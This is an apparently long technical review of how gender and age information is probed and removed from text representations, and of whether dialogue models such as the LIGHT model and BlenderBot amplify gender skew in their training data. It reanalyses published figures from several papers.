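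The sender transmits a small first batch in full, and the receiver trains a probe on it. The sender then encodes the next batch using the probe's predictions, so a label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A correct label takes 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 90%, 1 bit at 50%, and 3.3 bits at 10%. The receiver retrains the probe after each batch. A probe that learns gender from a few hundred examples gives a shorter total than one that needs a hundred thousand, even if both end up equally accurate. A longer total therefore means that the attribute is better hidden.

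The table gives the length in thousands of bits per thousand labels, or bits per label. With two equally common labels, each should take at most about one bit, because the sender could transmit 0 or 1, but the figures after scrubbing are close to 2. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained probes at eleven points, from 0.1% of the data up to 100%. If they counted all the labels up to each point instead of only the new ones, they would have counted every label about twice on average, since the eleven percentages add up to 200%.

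In that case, the true figure for gender in PAN's tweets is about 0.98 bits per label, close to the figure for a representation with no information about gender. The error wouldn't affect comparisons within a row of the table.

### What the probe was predicting

Funpedia's score of 29.8 after scrubbing is lower than the 33.3 the paper gives for random guessing among three labels, apparently because the probe labeled every sentence "male". If 81% of the sentences were about men, this probe's F1 would be 0.895 for men (2 × 0.81 / 1.81) and 0 for the other two labels, an average of 0.298. This share fits the counts Dinan and colleagues released, in which about 19,000 of 23,897 sentences are male.

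Funpedia clearly wasn't balanced, although the paper describes all its datasets that way. The description length also suggests this. With these label shares, a probe that had learned only how common each label was would need about 0.86 bits per label, almost exactly half of 1.73. So scrubbing probably removed everything this probe could find in Funpedia, and the right score for comparison is 29.8, not 33.3.

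The Wizard result is much less certain because the test set had only about 100 utterances. The margin of error is roughly ten points, so the score of 54.7 is consistent with no leakage or with about as much as Elazar and Goldberg found in tweets. The rise in the sentiment score from 85.1 to 93.2 after scrubbing probably comes from a few utterances rather than from a benefit of hiding gender.

The gender labels in ConvAI2 are a problem because they are a classifier's guesses. The file's only gender labels are the ABOUT labels, which, according to the data card on Hugging Face, came from a classifier by Dinan and colleagues.

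A probe trained on these labels learns to reproduce the classifier's guesses. The classifier was based on BERT, so it isn't surprising that BERT's representations predicted its output with an F1 of 80.3. Scrubbing made the guesses harder to recover, but this doesn't show that the original representations contained the gender of anyone in ConvAI2. The results for LIGHT and OpenSubtitles have the same weakness. The card also lists ConvAI2 validation and test files with the same number of examples and bytes, so they may be identical. If they are, the final test wasn't independent of any tuning on the validation set.

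The sentiment labels also came from software, VADER, which scores a text with fixed rules and a list of emotional words such as "great" and "awful". BERT can imitate such a tool almost perfectly without information about people. The experiments therefore show that hiding gender barely reduces performance when the task depends on a few emotional words. Performance could fall more on a task that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a reply is helpful.

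PAN's labels don't have this problem, because they were assigned by people and describe real authors. The test sets had 9,000 to 10,000 tweets. But a second experiment in the same paper gave a much weaker result. Using the tweets with both gender and age labels, the researchers scrubbed either attribute or both.

Scrubbing gender alone lowered the gender probe's F1 from 69.3 to 64.2. Scrubbing age alone lowered it more, to 62.6. Only scrubbing both brought F1 down to 54.4 for the gender probe and 53.8 for the age probe. The paper doesn't explain why scrubbing gender worked well in the first experiment but poorly in the second.

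### Removing gender without an adversary

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022), in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, replaced the adversary with a formula. It measures how many bits it takes to store a set of representations to a given precision. Representations that are all alike take few bits, and widely scattered ones take many. For n texts with d numbers each, arranged in a table Z, the rate per text is

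R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZᵀZ)

Here ε is the allowed error, I is the identity matrix, and the determinant (det) grows as the representations spread out in more directions. The researchers calculate this rate once for all the texts and once for women's and men's texts separately, then average the separate rates according to the size of each group. Training minimises

L(c(u), y) + λ(R for everyone − average R within each gender)

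The expression in brackets measures how much space is saved by storing women's and men's representations separately. If the two groups are scattered over the same region, storing them separately saves no space.

On PAN's tweets, the probe did no better than always giving the more common answer for either gender or age. The F1 score for mentions fell by at most one point. The researchers also removed both attributes at once and probed for four combined groups, such as women under 35. A probe for these groups still beat the baseline by 9.1 points after the Adversarial Scrubber, compared with 0.7 and 0 points after the two versions of the new method.

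A small saving doesn't guarantee that the representation contains no gender information. Suppose the representation were a single number, +1 for every man and −1 for every woman. The formula depends on the squares of these numbers, which are all 1, so it would give a saving of zero even though a probe could identify every author's gender. Training may never produce such a representation.

### Newer removal methods

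Recent work has mostly tried to defeat stronger probes. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. It would miss gender if, for example, two numbers were both high or both low for women, while exactly one of them was high for men. A *nonlinear* probe can learn such a pattern.

According to Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, a suitable nonlinear classifier can still partly recover protected attributes after both the Adversarial Scrubber and the rate-distortion method. Their method, Obliviator, changes the representation in small steps, each time reducing a measure of statistical dependence that covers nonlinear patterns while trying to keep the information the task needs. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes another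 approach that almost completely removed gender from word embeddings, even with three gender classes.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder e to compress BERT's representation x, and a decoder to rebuild x from e(x) and the gender label. Since the decoder already receives the gender, e(x) does not need to contain it. A second term in the loss penalises any remaining dependence between e(x) and gender.

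In tests on short professional biographies, the new method left a gender probe with about 56% accuracy on BERT representations, roughly chance for that dataset, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At a similar level of gender leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it had the profession labels during removal. With representations from the language model LLaMA, the new method kept profession accuracy at 81%, but the gender probe still scored about 63%.

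Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes gender completely if the decoder rebuilds the representation perfectly, the compressed version is exactly independent of gender, and gender is independent of everything else in the text. The last condition is false for biographies, because men and women are unevenly distributed among professions. The researchers didn't test their method on PAN's tweets or the dialogue datasets, so the 2021 and 2022 results on those haven't been checked against it. Their work reduces the resources needed for removal, but it doesn't overturn Elazar and Goldberg's warning that one adversary's failure to detect an attribute is weak evidence that the attribute has gone.

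### What leakage shows about decisions

If a representation contained no information about gender, the program's decisions couldn't differ by gender on average, because they depend only on the representation. More generally, the decisions can't differ by more than the representations do. When men and women are equally common, the formula that links accuracy to differences between texts therefore sets a limit. If *a* is the accuracy of the best possible probe,

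difference in the rate of "yes" answers ≤ 2*a* − 1

This limit allows for much larger differences than researchers have found in PAN's tweets. After BERT was trained in the ordinary way to predict mentions, a probe on its representations identified gender correctly 68.5% of the time, which would allow a difference of at least 37 percentage points. Based on Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's figures, the actual difference in how often the task classifier predicted a mention was about two points. It was still about two points after their method had reduced the gender probe's accuracy to the baseline. The representations contained clues to gender, but the task classifier made little use of them.

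Elazar and Goldberg wrote that decisions based on leaky representations "likely condition on" demographic attributes. The PAN results don't support that conclusion, at least when the task has little to do with gender and both genders have the same share of each label.

Differences in decisions can also grow while leakage stays the same. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested this with race, using dialect as a stand-in. They kept DeepMoji's encoder fixed and trained sentiment classifiers on data in which one group's share of the happy tweets rose from 50% to 80%. The race probe's score stayed at 87–88%, but the gap between the two groups in how often the classifier recognised a tweet's true sentiment rose from 15 to 41 percentage points. The encoder provided the same information each time, but the skewed labels made race more useful for predicting sentiment in the training data.

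To find out whether a program treats women and men differently, researchers have to compare its decisions, including its errors, for the two groups. A probe can identify a risk before anyone has built the final classifier, and it can reveal that a stored representation exposes private information about a person. Privacy may justify removing an attribute even if no decision depends on it.

Removing this information can also make decisions less fair. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the correct answer is "yes" more often for one group than for another. If a representation has the same distribution in both groups, a classifier that uses it must predict "yes" equally often for both. If "yes" is correct for 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 40%, and one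 group's rate may be higher than the other's.

In one of their datasets, Dutch, removing the protected attribute reduced the gap in "yes" answers from 30 percentage points to 1 but increased their measure of the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. The gap in error rates widened in four of their seven tests and narrowed in three, including both tests on chest X-rays. None of the data were texts, and the researchers had exaggerated the differences between groups by discarding some examples, but the argument doesn't depend on the kind of data.

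Parikh and colleagues had more success with a weaker requirement, that the representation look the same only among people with the same correct answer. In the Dutch data, this left an error gap of 0.03 with almost no loss of predictive performance. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced tweets avoid the conflict because the men and women in them mention other users equally often. The conflict is unavoidable in a set of CVs where 80% of the people labelled as managers are men, and someone has to decide whether those labels are correct before deciding how much gender information to remove.

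## Whether skewed dialogues produce skewed replies

The classifiers trained on PAN's tweets encoded information about gender, but it hardly affected their decisions. Training data can affect a chatbot's output in more ways, because a chatbot generates every word of its reply. A chatbot trained on conversations with three male words for every female one might reproduce that ratio in its replies, reduce it or exaggerate it.

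To test whether skewed dialogues produce skewed replies, researchers have to change a model's training and then count the words it writes. Dinan and colleagues did this in 2019 with LIGHT, the most male-skewed of the six dialogue datasets they had examined. They concluded that dialogue models amplify the skew in their data.

### Measuring amplification

A model *amplifies* a skew if its output is more skewed than the data it was trained on. For gendered words, the simplest measure is

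amplification = male share of the model's gendered words − male share of gendered words in its training data

If the shares are 88% and 73%, the amplification is 15 percentage points. Zero means the model reproduces the skew, and a negative value means the model reduces it.

Comparing the share of gendered words in the training dialogues with the share in a model's replies requires the same word list for both. The prompts matter too, since a model replying to a king will probably write "sir" more often than one replying to a milkmaid. Researchers therefore often compare a model's replies with what people wrote at the same point in the same conversations.

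A model can amplify a skew even if it has learned the proportions correctly. Suppose that after the words "I am the", it gives "king" a probability of 60% and "queen" 40%. If it picks words at random according to these probabilities, it will write "king" 60% of the time, but if it always picks the likelier word, it will write "king" every time.

### The LIGHT model

Dinan and colleagues used a Transformer, the kind of network behind most current chatbots, with eight layers for reading the conversation and eight for writing the reply. It first learned to write Reddit comments from about 2.2 billion examples. The researchers then *fine-tuned* it, continuing its training on a smaller dataset, LIGHT's conversations. The model wrote replies using beam search, keeping the five most probable partial sentences at each step. This is closer to always picking the most likely word than to picking at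 random.

The researchers sorted the test conversations into four bins by whether the human reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. The model then wrote its own reply to each conversation.

| Human reply contains | Share of test set (%) | Gendered words in model's replies (% of all words) | Male share of model's gendered words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.65 | 2.37 | 88.39 |
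| Only male words | 27.21 | 3.66 | 90.26 |
| Only female words | 7.61 | 2.44 | 77.99 |
| Both | 4.63 | 3.05 | 80.05 |

Where people had used only female words, nearly 78% of the model's gendered words were male. In one such conversation, a character had just introduced herself as Abigail, and the model replied, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." (The human reply praised the name, and it seems to be in the female-only group just because it contains "Abigail".)

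The model never saw the human replies, so it had no indication that a conversation belonged to this group. If the conversations had not affected its output at all, its male share would have been about the same in all four groups. They did have some effect, because the male share was 78% in this group, lower than the 88% and 90% in the two largest groups.

The share for all replies together is a better measure of amplification. The paper doesn't give it, but it can be estimated by weighting the groups by size, if replies are about equally long in each:

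male share = (w₁g₁m₁ + … + w₄g₄m₄) / (w₁g₁ + … + w₄g₄)

Here w is a group's share of the test set, g is its rate of gendered words and m is the male share of those words. The result is 88% for the model and 73.5% for the human replies. The human figure nearly matches the 73.4% in LIGHT's training set, so the model amplifies the skew by between 14 and 15 points.

The gap between male and female words is wider in the model's replies than in people's, mostly because the model uses more male words. People used about 127 male words and 46 female words per 10,000 in these replies, while the model used about 243 and 33.

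### Was LIGHT the cause?

The model was trained on far more text from Reddit than from LIGHT, and about 70% of Reddit's gendered words are male, so its tendency to use male words could have come from Reddit. An appendix to the paper gives results for two other models, labelled "Reddit Base" and "ConvAI2 FT" without explanation. They are presumably the model before fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on ConvAI2, both replying to the LIGHT test conversations. The overall figures below are estimated with the same formula.

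| Replies written by | Gendered words (% of all words) | Male share, all replies (%) | Male share where people used only female words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.7 | 74 | 0 |
| Model trained on Reddit only | 2.5 | 74 | 53 |
| Model fine-tuned on ConvAI2 | 1.0 | 71 | 52 |
| Model fine-tuned on LIGHT | 2.8 | 88 | 78 |

If the labels mean what they seem to, Reddit doesn't fully explain the skew. The male share rose from 74% to 88% after the model was trained on LIGHT.

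LIGHT's male share doesn't explain the increase either. It is less than four points higher than Reddit's, but the LIGHT model's replies were much more skewed. One reason may be that LIGHT is small and full of stock characters. The LIGHT model's 20 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the", included two gendered nouns, "king" and "knight". A model that repeats a few common phrases will repeat their gendered words too.

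The ConvAI2 result comes closest to testing whether a balanced dataset produces balanced replies. ConvAI2 has equal numbers of male and female words, but male words made up 71% of the gendered words in replies from the model fine-tuned on it. However, the model was replying to characters from LIGHT, such as kings and merchants, and its replies had less in common with the human ones than any other model's did. The share of male words might have been close to 50% in conversations about pets and hobbies.

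### Swapping words, adding dialogues and marking replies

Dinan and colleagues tried three remedies, separately and together. Each changed the training in a different way, so the results also help show what caused the skew.

In *counterfactual data augmentation*, a program copies every dialogue that contains a gendered word and replaces each such word in the copy with its partner from a list, so that "the king lost his crown" becomes "the queen lost her crown". The model then trains on both versions. The method takes little effort but makes grammatical mistakes. If the list pairs "her" with "his", for example, "I saw her" becomes "I saw his".

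In the next remedy, *targeted collection*, crowdworkers played LIGHT's new and gender-swapped characters, more of whom were female than male. The instructions were to imagine a world where men and women were equal. The crowdworkers produced 507 new dialogues with 6,658 utterances, about 6% the size of the original dataset.

The third method, *bias-controlled training*, labels the dialogues without changing them. Before training, a program sorts each human reply into one of the four bins and adds a marker for that bin, called a control token, to the end of the conversation so far. The model learns that replies after the "only female" marker contain words such as "queen", while those after the "neither" marker contain no gendered words. Whoever runs the model later can choose the marker.

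| Training | Gendered words (% of all words) | Male share, all replies (%) | Male share where people used only female words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIGHT | 2.8 | 88 | 78 |
| With swapped copies | 1.1 | 68 | 56 |
| With new dialogues | 3.2 | 83 | 72 |
| With control tokens | 2.2 | 77 | 3 |
| All three | 2.7 | 75 | 7 |

The swapped copies are the best evidence that LIGHT's gender balance affects the replies, because they change which gender the words refer to and little else, and the male share fell by about 20 points. It didn't fall to 50%, perhaps because the test conversations were the original, male-heavy ones and the model had learned from Reddit first.

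Swapping also cut the rate of gendered words by more than half, possibly because beam search favors likely word sequences. If the model had given "king" a probability of 30% and "farmer" 20%, training on swapped copies might leave "king" and "queen" with 15% each, so beam search would favor "farmer".

The new dialogues made less difference, as one would expect from their small number. Even if exactly half of their gendered words were female, adding 6% more text would lower LIGHT's male share only from 73.4% to about 72%. The model's male share fell further, from 88% to 83%, but some of that fall may be chance, because the paper reports only one result for each kind of training. Eaton and Naghavi repeated the baseline and got a lower male share.

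The models behind the impressive-looking results in the last two rows of the table had help. For each test conversation, the researchers supplied the marker for the bin of the actual human reply. The model therefore had advance information about whether a person had used male or female words, which a chatbot in ordinary use can't have. Even with the right markers, the combined model's male share was 75%, about the same as people's, so it reproduced LIGHT's skew instead of removing it.

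The researchers also ran a fairer test, using one marker for every conversation. With the "neither" marker, at most 0.24% of the combined model's words were gendered in any of the four groups. Its replies overlapped with the human ones slightly more than the original model's did.

With the "both" marker, about half of the gendered words were male, but nearly one word in ten was gendered, compared with fewer than one in fifty in human replies. The markers therefore work well for keeping gendered words out of a chatbot's replies, but they are a clumsy way to make it mention men and women equally often.

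### Offensiveness and human judgement

Dinan and colleagues also ran the replies through a classifier that labels text as safe or offensive. It flagged 13.0% of the human replies, 14.25% of those from the original LIGHT model and 10.37% of those from the combined model.

Part of this improvement may come from fewer replies containing gendered words. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Dialogue Generation* (Lau, 2021), a master's dissertation, ran a safety classifier on replies from four other dialogue datasets. The classifier flagged 3.6% of replies without gendered words, 6.1% of those with only male words and 7.6% of those with only female words. A model that uses words like "queen" and "king" in fewer replies would therefore get fewer flags even if it were no politer.

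For the human evaluation, Dinan and colleagues collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and the models. The combined model used the "neither" marker throughout. Evaluators read two conversations at a time, one with each model, and judged which model was more engaging and which model's gender was harder to predict. The researchers had found that asking about gender worked better than asking directly about sexism.

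The combined model's gender was significantly harder to predict, and evaluators found the model just as engaging. The gender result is almost guaranteed, because a speaker who never says "I am a king" gives fewer clues to its gender. The engagingness result matters more, since avoiding gendered words could easily have made the chatbot dull. But 100 conversations may be too few to detect a modest difference.

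### A chatbot trained on ConvAI2 and Wizard

In 2020 Facebook released BlenderBot, a larger chatbot that it had trained on Reddit and then fine-tuned on ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia, Empathetic Dialogues and Blended Skill Talk. Lau counted the replies with gendered words in each training set. The male share here is the number of replies with a male word, divided by that number plus the number with a female word. It is 53% in ConvAI2, 70% in Wizard of Wikipedia and 58% in all four datasets together.

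(Lau's count also suggests that a misplaced decimal point does explain Wizard's 0.076% rate of gendered words in the 2019 table. Nearly 12% of Wizard's replies contain a gendered word, so at that rate they would have to average more than 150 words.)

Three studies compared BlenderBot's replies with human ones. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) used prompts from both ConvAI2 and Reddit, while *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) and Lau used only ConvAI2. These are the male shares of replies, calculated from their figures:

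| Study | Prompts | People (%) | BlenderBot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* | ConvAI2 | 57 | 51 |
| *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* | ConvAI2 | 52 | 63 |
| Lau | ConvAI2 | 57 | 56 |
| *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* | Reddit | 73 | 79 |

On ConvAI2 prompts, BlenderBot softened the skew in one study, amplified it in another and reproduced it in the third. The studies may have used different word lists or samples, since even the figures for people differ. Chance is also a factor, because only about 230 of the 2,000 replies Lau tested contained gendered words, which gives a margin of error of about six points. These results don't support a general claim that chatbots amplify the skew in their data.

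The gender skew in a chatbot's replies can depend heavily on the prompts. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* reports that the same model's male share was 51% with ConvAI2 prompts and 79% with Reddit prompts. A single figure for a chatbot's skew therefore means little without a description of the conversations used to measure it.

None of these studies can separate the effect of ConvAI2 from that of Wizard, because BlenderBot was trained on both. Separating them would require fine-tuning two copies of one model, one on each dataset, and testing both on the same prompts. The unexplained ConvAI2 result from 2019 provides half of this comparison. There seems to be no published equivalent for Wizard, and no experiment that fine-tuned a chatbot on Funpedia and counted the gendered words in its replies.

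Control tokens worked on BlenderBot too. With the "neither" marker, the share of replies containing a male word fell from 4.3% to 0.8% on ConvAI2 prompts and from 10.4% to 4.4% on Reddit prompts. A safety classifier also flagged about half as many replies to Reddit prompts with the marker as without it. But in conversations designed to provoke the chatbot, the marker evidently made no real difference to how acceptable people found its replies. They rated 55.6% acceptable with the marker and 55.0% without it.

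Lau repeated the training on a smaller version of BlenderBot and found that it rarely used gendered words even when it received no marker. This is probably because about 86% of its training replies had the "neither" marker and every gendered reply followed a marker that indicated it, so the model learned to use gendered words mainly after those markers.

### Steering by speaker, listener and subject

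A word list can control whether a reply mentions a woman, but not whether it sounds as if a woman is speaking. In 2020 Dinan and colleagues therefore replaced the word list with their classifier, which labels the gender of the person discussed (ABOUT), the listener (TO) and the speaker (AS). They used it to label 250,000 Reddit utterances and put each label in front of its utterance as a control token.

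They then fine-tuned three models on these utterances, one for each role. Each model generated 1,000 replies to ConvAI2 prompts with the female token and 1,000 with the male token. For comparison, another model used tokens based on whether an utterance had more male or more female words.

| Token | Gendered words, female token | Male share, female token (%) | Gendered words, male token | Male share, male token (%) |
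|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABOUT | 1,151 | 19.7 | 800 | 91.6 |
| TO | 246 | 48.0 | 372 | 75.0 |
| AS | 227 | 51.0 | 402 | 71.6 |
| Word list | 1,158 | 18.2 | 1,459 | 94.8 |

The ABOUT token worked nearly as well as the word list, because people who discuss someone usually say "he" or "she". The other two tokens changed the male share by 21 to 27 points, which is too large a change to be chance even with a few hundred words. They also affected style. One reply with the male AS token was "You can do it bro!", and one with the female AS token began with "Awwww".

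The female AS and TO tokens produced about as many male words as female ones. Dinan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's training data. Fewer than half of the gendered words spoken by ConvAI2's female characters are female, and in film subtitles a third are. The researchers compare this to the Bechdel test, which a story passes if it has two women who talk to each other about something other than a man.

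The table has no row for replies without a token, so it can't show which token moved the model further from its usual behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether a skewed dataset produces skewed replies, because all the training text came from Reddit and ConvAI2 supplied only the prompts. The results do show that a model picks up the associations in imputed labels, such as "bro" with male speakers, whether or not they are accurate.

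### Experiments on recent language models

*Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method for changing a language model's training documents and observing the effect. In the nearest recent equivalent to swapping words in LIGHT, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Afterwards, the models' accuracy differed less between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. This held for both model sizes tested and for both male and female stereotypes.

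This is good evidence that the gender of people in training text affects what a model learns about professions. However, the study measured accuracy on test sentences, not the words a model produces in conversation.

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examines systems that translate speech into languages where many words for people have a masculine and a feminine form. The training data were mostly masculine, and so were the translations. But terms that were usually feminine in training weren't necessarily feminine in translation. The systems seem to have learned a general preference for the masculine rather than each term's usual gender, so correcting the balance for one profession might not be enough to correct how a system translates it.

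Other researchers fine-tune finished models towards a chosen gender balance. In *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 wrote children's stories about people in various professions. The lawyer was a woman in only 18% of the stories that began with one, although 41% of American lawyers are women. Fine-tuning towards equal numbers reduced the imbalance. Among six professions left out of this training, the balance improved for four and worsened for two, so the model had partly learned a general rule and partly a set of separate corrections.

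The method of fine-tuning can matter as much as the target. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several methods by how closely a model's gender shares for occupations match a target. With a target of equal shares for a list of American occupations, Qwen2.5-7B was off by an average of 31 percentage points before fine-tuning and 6 points after fine-tuning with the paper's own method.

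With direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to prefer one reply to another, the error was 50 points. This is the largest error possible, and it means the model gave each occupation the same gender every time. It is an extreme version of the king and queen example, but caused by the training rather than the way of picking words.

The same paper reports that models without fine-tuning exaggerate real imbalances, such as the shortage of women among software developers, 21% of whom are women in the United States. The paper compares the models' output with the workforce, not with the training data, so the exaggeration isn't necessarily amplification in the sense used here. If only 10% of the developers in the training text were women, a model that portrayed 15% of developers as women would exaggerate the imbalance in the workforce but reduce the one in its data.

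Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which could compound any amplification of bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they measured the gap between men and women in how well the model recognised a person's profession.

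In one version, each new biography began with the opening of a human-written one. The score rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 19.4 after the fifth round. In the other, the model saw three human-written examples and then wrote a biography from scratch. The score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test (24.6%, against 25% for chance), so the smaller gap is little evidence of progress.

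Proskurina and colleagues write that training on synthetic text "consistently amplifies" gender bias. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions before general knowledge had fallen much. The later rounds are less consistent. On another test, of how often the model prefers a stereotyped sentence, neither version ended more than one point above its starting score. The experiment also kept the share of men and women in the human biographies fixed, so it can't show whether a more balanced starting set would have slowed the growth in bias.

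### Who gives the feedback, and the missing experiments on age

The people who rate a model's replies also shape its output. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) describes fine-tuning copies of seven models on ratings from either women or men. The copies trained on women's ratings produced text that averaged 0.035 lower on the study's toxicity score. Training on women's ratings of toxicity had no significant effect on how emotionally aware the models' replies were.

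This result is relevant to datasets such as OpenAssistant, where 89% of the contributors who answered a survey were men. It suggests that a different mix of raters would have produced a somewhat different assistant. But the experiment compares all-female with all-male feedback, so moving from 89% men to 50% would presumably have a smaller effect.

The same experiment compared raters by politics and ethnicity, but not by age. Experiments that change the ages of the people who wrote or rated the training data are hard to find. Researchers have instead measured how finished models write for people of different ages. According to *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three language models used more words about innovation and energy in messages aimed at younger people, and more about tradition and experience in those aimed at older people. Messages for young adults were also much less formal.

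Those differences could come from a shortage of older writers in the training data, from stereotypes in what people of all ages write, or from accurate knowledge of what each group likes to read. An experiment with existing data could separate some of these explanations. In the conversations that Jansen and colleagues selected from the British National Corpus, speakers in their twenties produced four times as many utterances as those over 50. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on those conversations as they are and another on an equally large sample with the ratio reversed, then count how often each copy uses "cool" and "wonderful".

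## Testing dialogue models with names, personas and descriptions

In a *paired test*, researchers make two versions of a conversation that differ only in a sign of gender or age, such as a name or a pronoun, and compare the chatbot's replies. Counting gendered words in replies to unpaired conversations can't show whether the chatbot treats women and men differently, because the conversations themselves may differ.

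*Does Gender Matter?* (Liu, Dacon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a chatbot's reply changing with the pronoun in a remark. When told "he has a really cute laugh and smile", the chatbot gives a reply that begins "He really is the sweetest." When "she" replaces "he", it replies "She cute but she is also kinda evil."

Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the pronoun made the difference. But one pair can't show that the model is harsher about women in general. The reply might also have changed if someone had swapped "laugh" and "smile", and another sentence might give the opposite result. Researchers therefore use many pairs and compare averages:

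difference = average score of replies to the male versions − average score of replies to the female versions

Liu and colleagues call a model fair on a measure if the expected difference in scores is zero. The score might be 1 for an offensive reply and 0 for any other.

A paired test measures how a finished model behaves but doesn't show where it learned that behavior. The chatbot in the example is a partial exception. Liu and colleagues trained this retrieval model from scratch on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, so its associations with "he" and "she" must have come from Twitter. But the cause may not be that Twitter users mentioned men and women unequally often. The model could have learned the same associations if users mentioned both equally often but were ruder about women.

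Most chatbots learn from several datasets in turn, so the source of a bias is hard to trace without changing the training data, as Dinan and colleagues did with LIGHT.

### Gendered word pairs in 2020

Liu and colleagues made 300,000 pairs from other Twitter conversations by replacing words such as "he", "dad" and "husband" with "she", "mom" and "wife". They tested the retrieval model and a generative model, also trained on Twitter.

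| Measure | Generative, male version | Generative, female version | Retrieval, male version | Retrieval, female version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 36.8 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Clearly negative replies (%) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 22 | 35 | 138 | 147 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the generative model's use of career words. With 300,000 pairs, however, even the retrieval model's tiny difference in negative replies is significant.

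Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems are less friendly when they talk to women, but the words their test changes, such as "he" and "dad", usually refer to the person discussed, not the person addressed. In the terms Dinan and colleagues introduced the same year, the test mostly changes the ABOUT label, not the TO label. A rude remark about an absent woman is still objectionable, but it isn't evidence that female users get ruder replies.

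The gap may also come partly from the software that detected offensive replies. Lau's safety classifier flagged replies with only female words more often than replies with only male words. If the detector in this study did something similar, it would flag replies containing "she" more often even if they were no ruder.

### Introducing a chatbot to Martha

A name is closer to what a chatbot might learn about a real user. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for twelve turns. One copy always began with "Hi! My name is" followed by one of 383 names that Americans give mostly to girls or mostly to boys. The researchers also gave both copies random personas, so the conversations weren't strict pairs, but the personas should average out over roughly 920,000 conversations per model.

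The largest version of BlenderBot used words such as "fashion", "mall" and "waitress" more often after women's names, and words such as "finance", "poker" and "fisherman" more often after men's names. Other words, such as "broccoli" for women and "planet" for men, fit no obvious stereotype.

One name can distort such a list. BlenderBot's reply to "Martha" was in capital letters and contained the words "that name". It was probably quoting a much-mocked line from the film *Batman v Superman*, "Why did you say that name?" This may be why "why" is near the top of the women's list. With only a few names in a test, researchers could easily mistake such a quirk for a gender difference.

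Smith and Williams also used the classifier that Dinan and colleagues had trained to guess the gender of speakers and listeners. If the name had no effect on the conversation, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. It was right 51.4% of the time for the largest BlenderBot. Its accuracy exceeded 50% by 1.53 points for names given almost exclusively to one gender and by 0.15 points for the least gendered names, which suggests that the gender associated with a name mattered, not just the quirks of individual names.

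The classifier is weak: on ConvAI2's human conversations, it identified the characters' gender only about 54% of the time. BlenderBot's replies could therefore have differed much more than the small effect of 1.4 points suggests.

Smith and Williams conclude that larger models tend to show more gender bias, but bias didn't rise steadily with size across their three BlenderBot models. The excess was 0.57 points for the smallest, 0.20 for the middle one and 1.40 for the largest.

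They also tried openings such as "Hi! I am an elderly woman", which combine an adjective with a gendered noun. The excess for the largest BlenderBot rose to 2.92 points, twice as high as when the speaker revealed a gender through a name.

### Chatbots that play a woman or a man

In *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) gave the chatbot itself a gender by putting a line such as "I am a woman" before the conversation. They tested the smallest BlenderBot and DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit discussions.

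The researchers ran four tests. A reply failed if it was offensive, reacted positively to an insult about a group, or reacted negatively to a statement that members of a group can do a certain job. In the fourth test, the researchers asked questions such as "What is the chef's name?", and a reply failed if it contained a gendered pronoun. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed.

| Persona | BlenderBot, average of four tests | DialoGPT, average of four tests | BlenderBot, pronoun test | DialoGPT, pronoun test |
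|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 77.4 | 35.9 | 60.2 |
| Woman | 86.3 | 89.0 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Man | 85.5 | 88.8 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| Non-binary | 84.5 | 89.1 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| Transgender | 86.7 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 87.6 |

The woman and man personas scored almost the same. The largest gap was in BlenderBot's reactions to statements about jobs, where 86.2% of the woman persona's replies passed and 82.4% of the man persona's. With 629 prompts, the margin of error for that difference is about four points, assuming the two sets of replies are independent, so the gap could be due to chance.

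Having no persona made a much larger difference. Without one, BlenderBot answered the question about the chef with "I don't know his name", whereas with a persona it replied that it didn't know the chef but wasn't a good cook itself. Sheng and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model something else to talk about.

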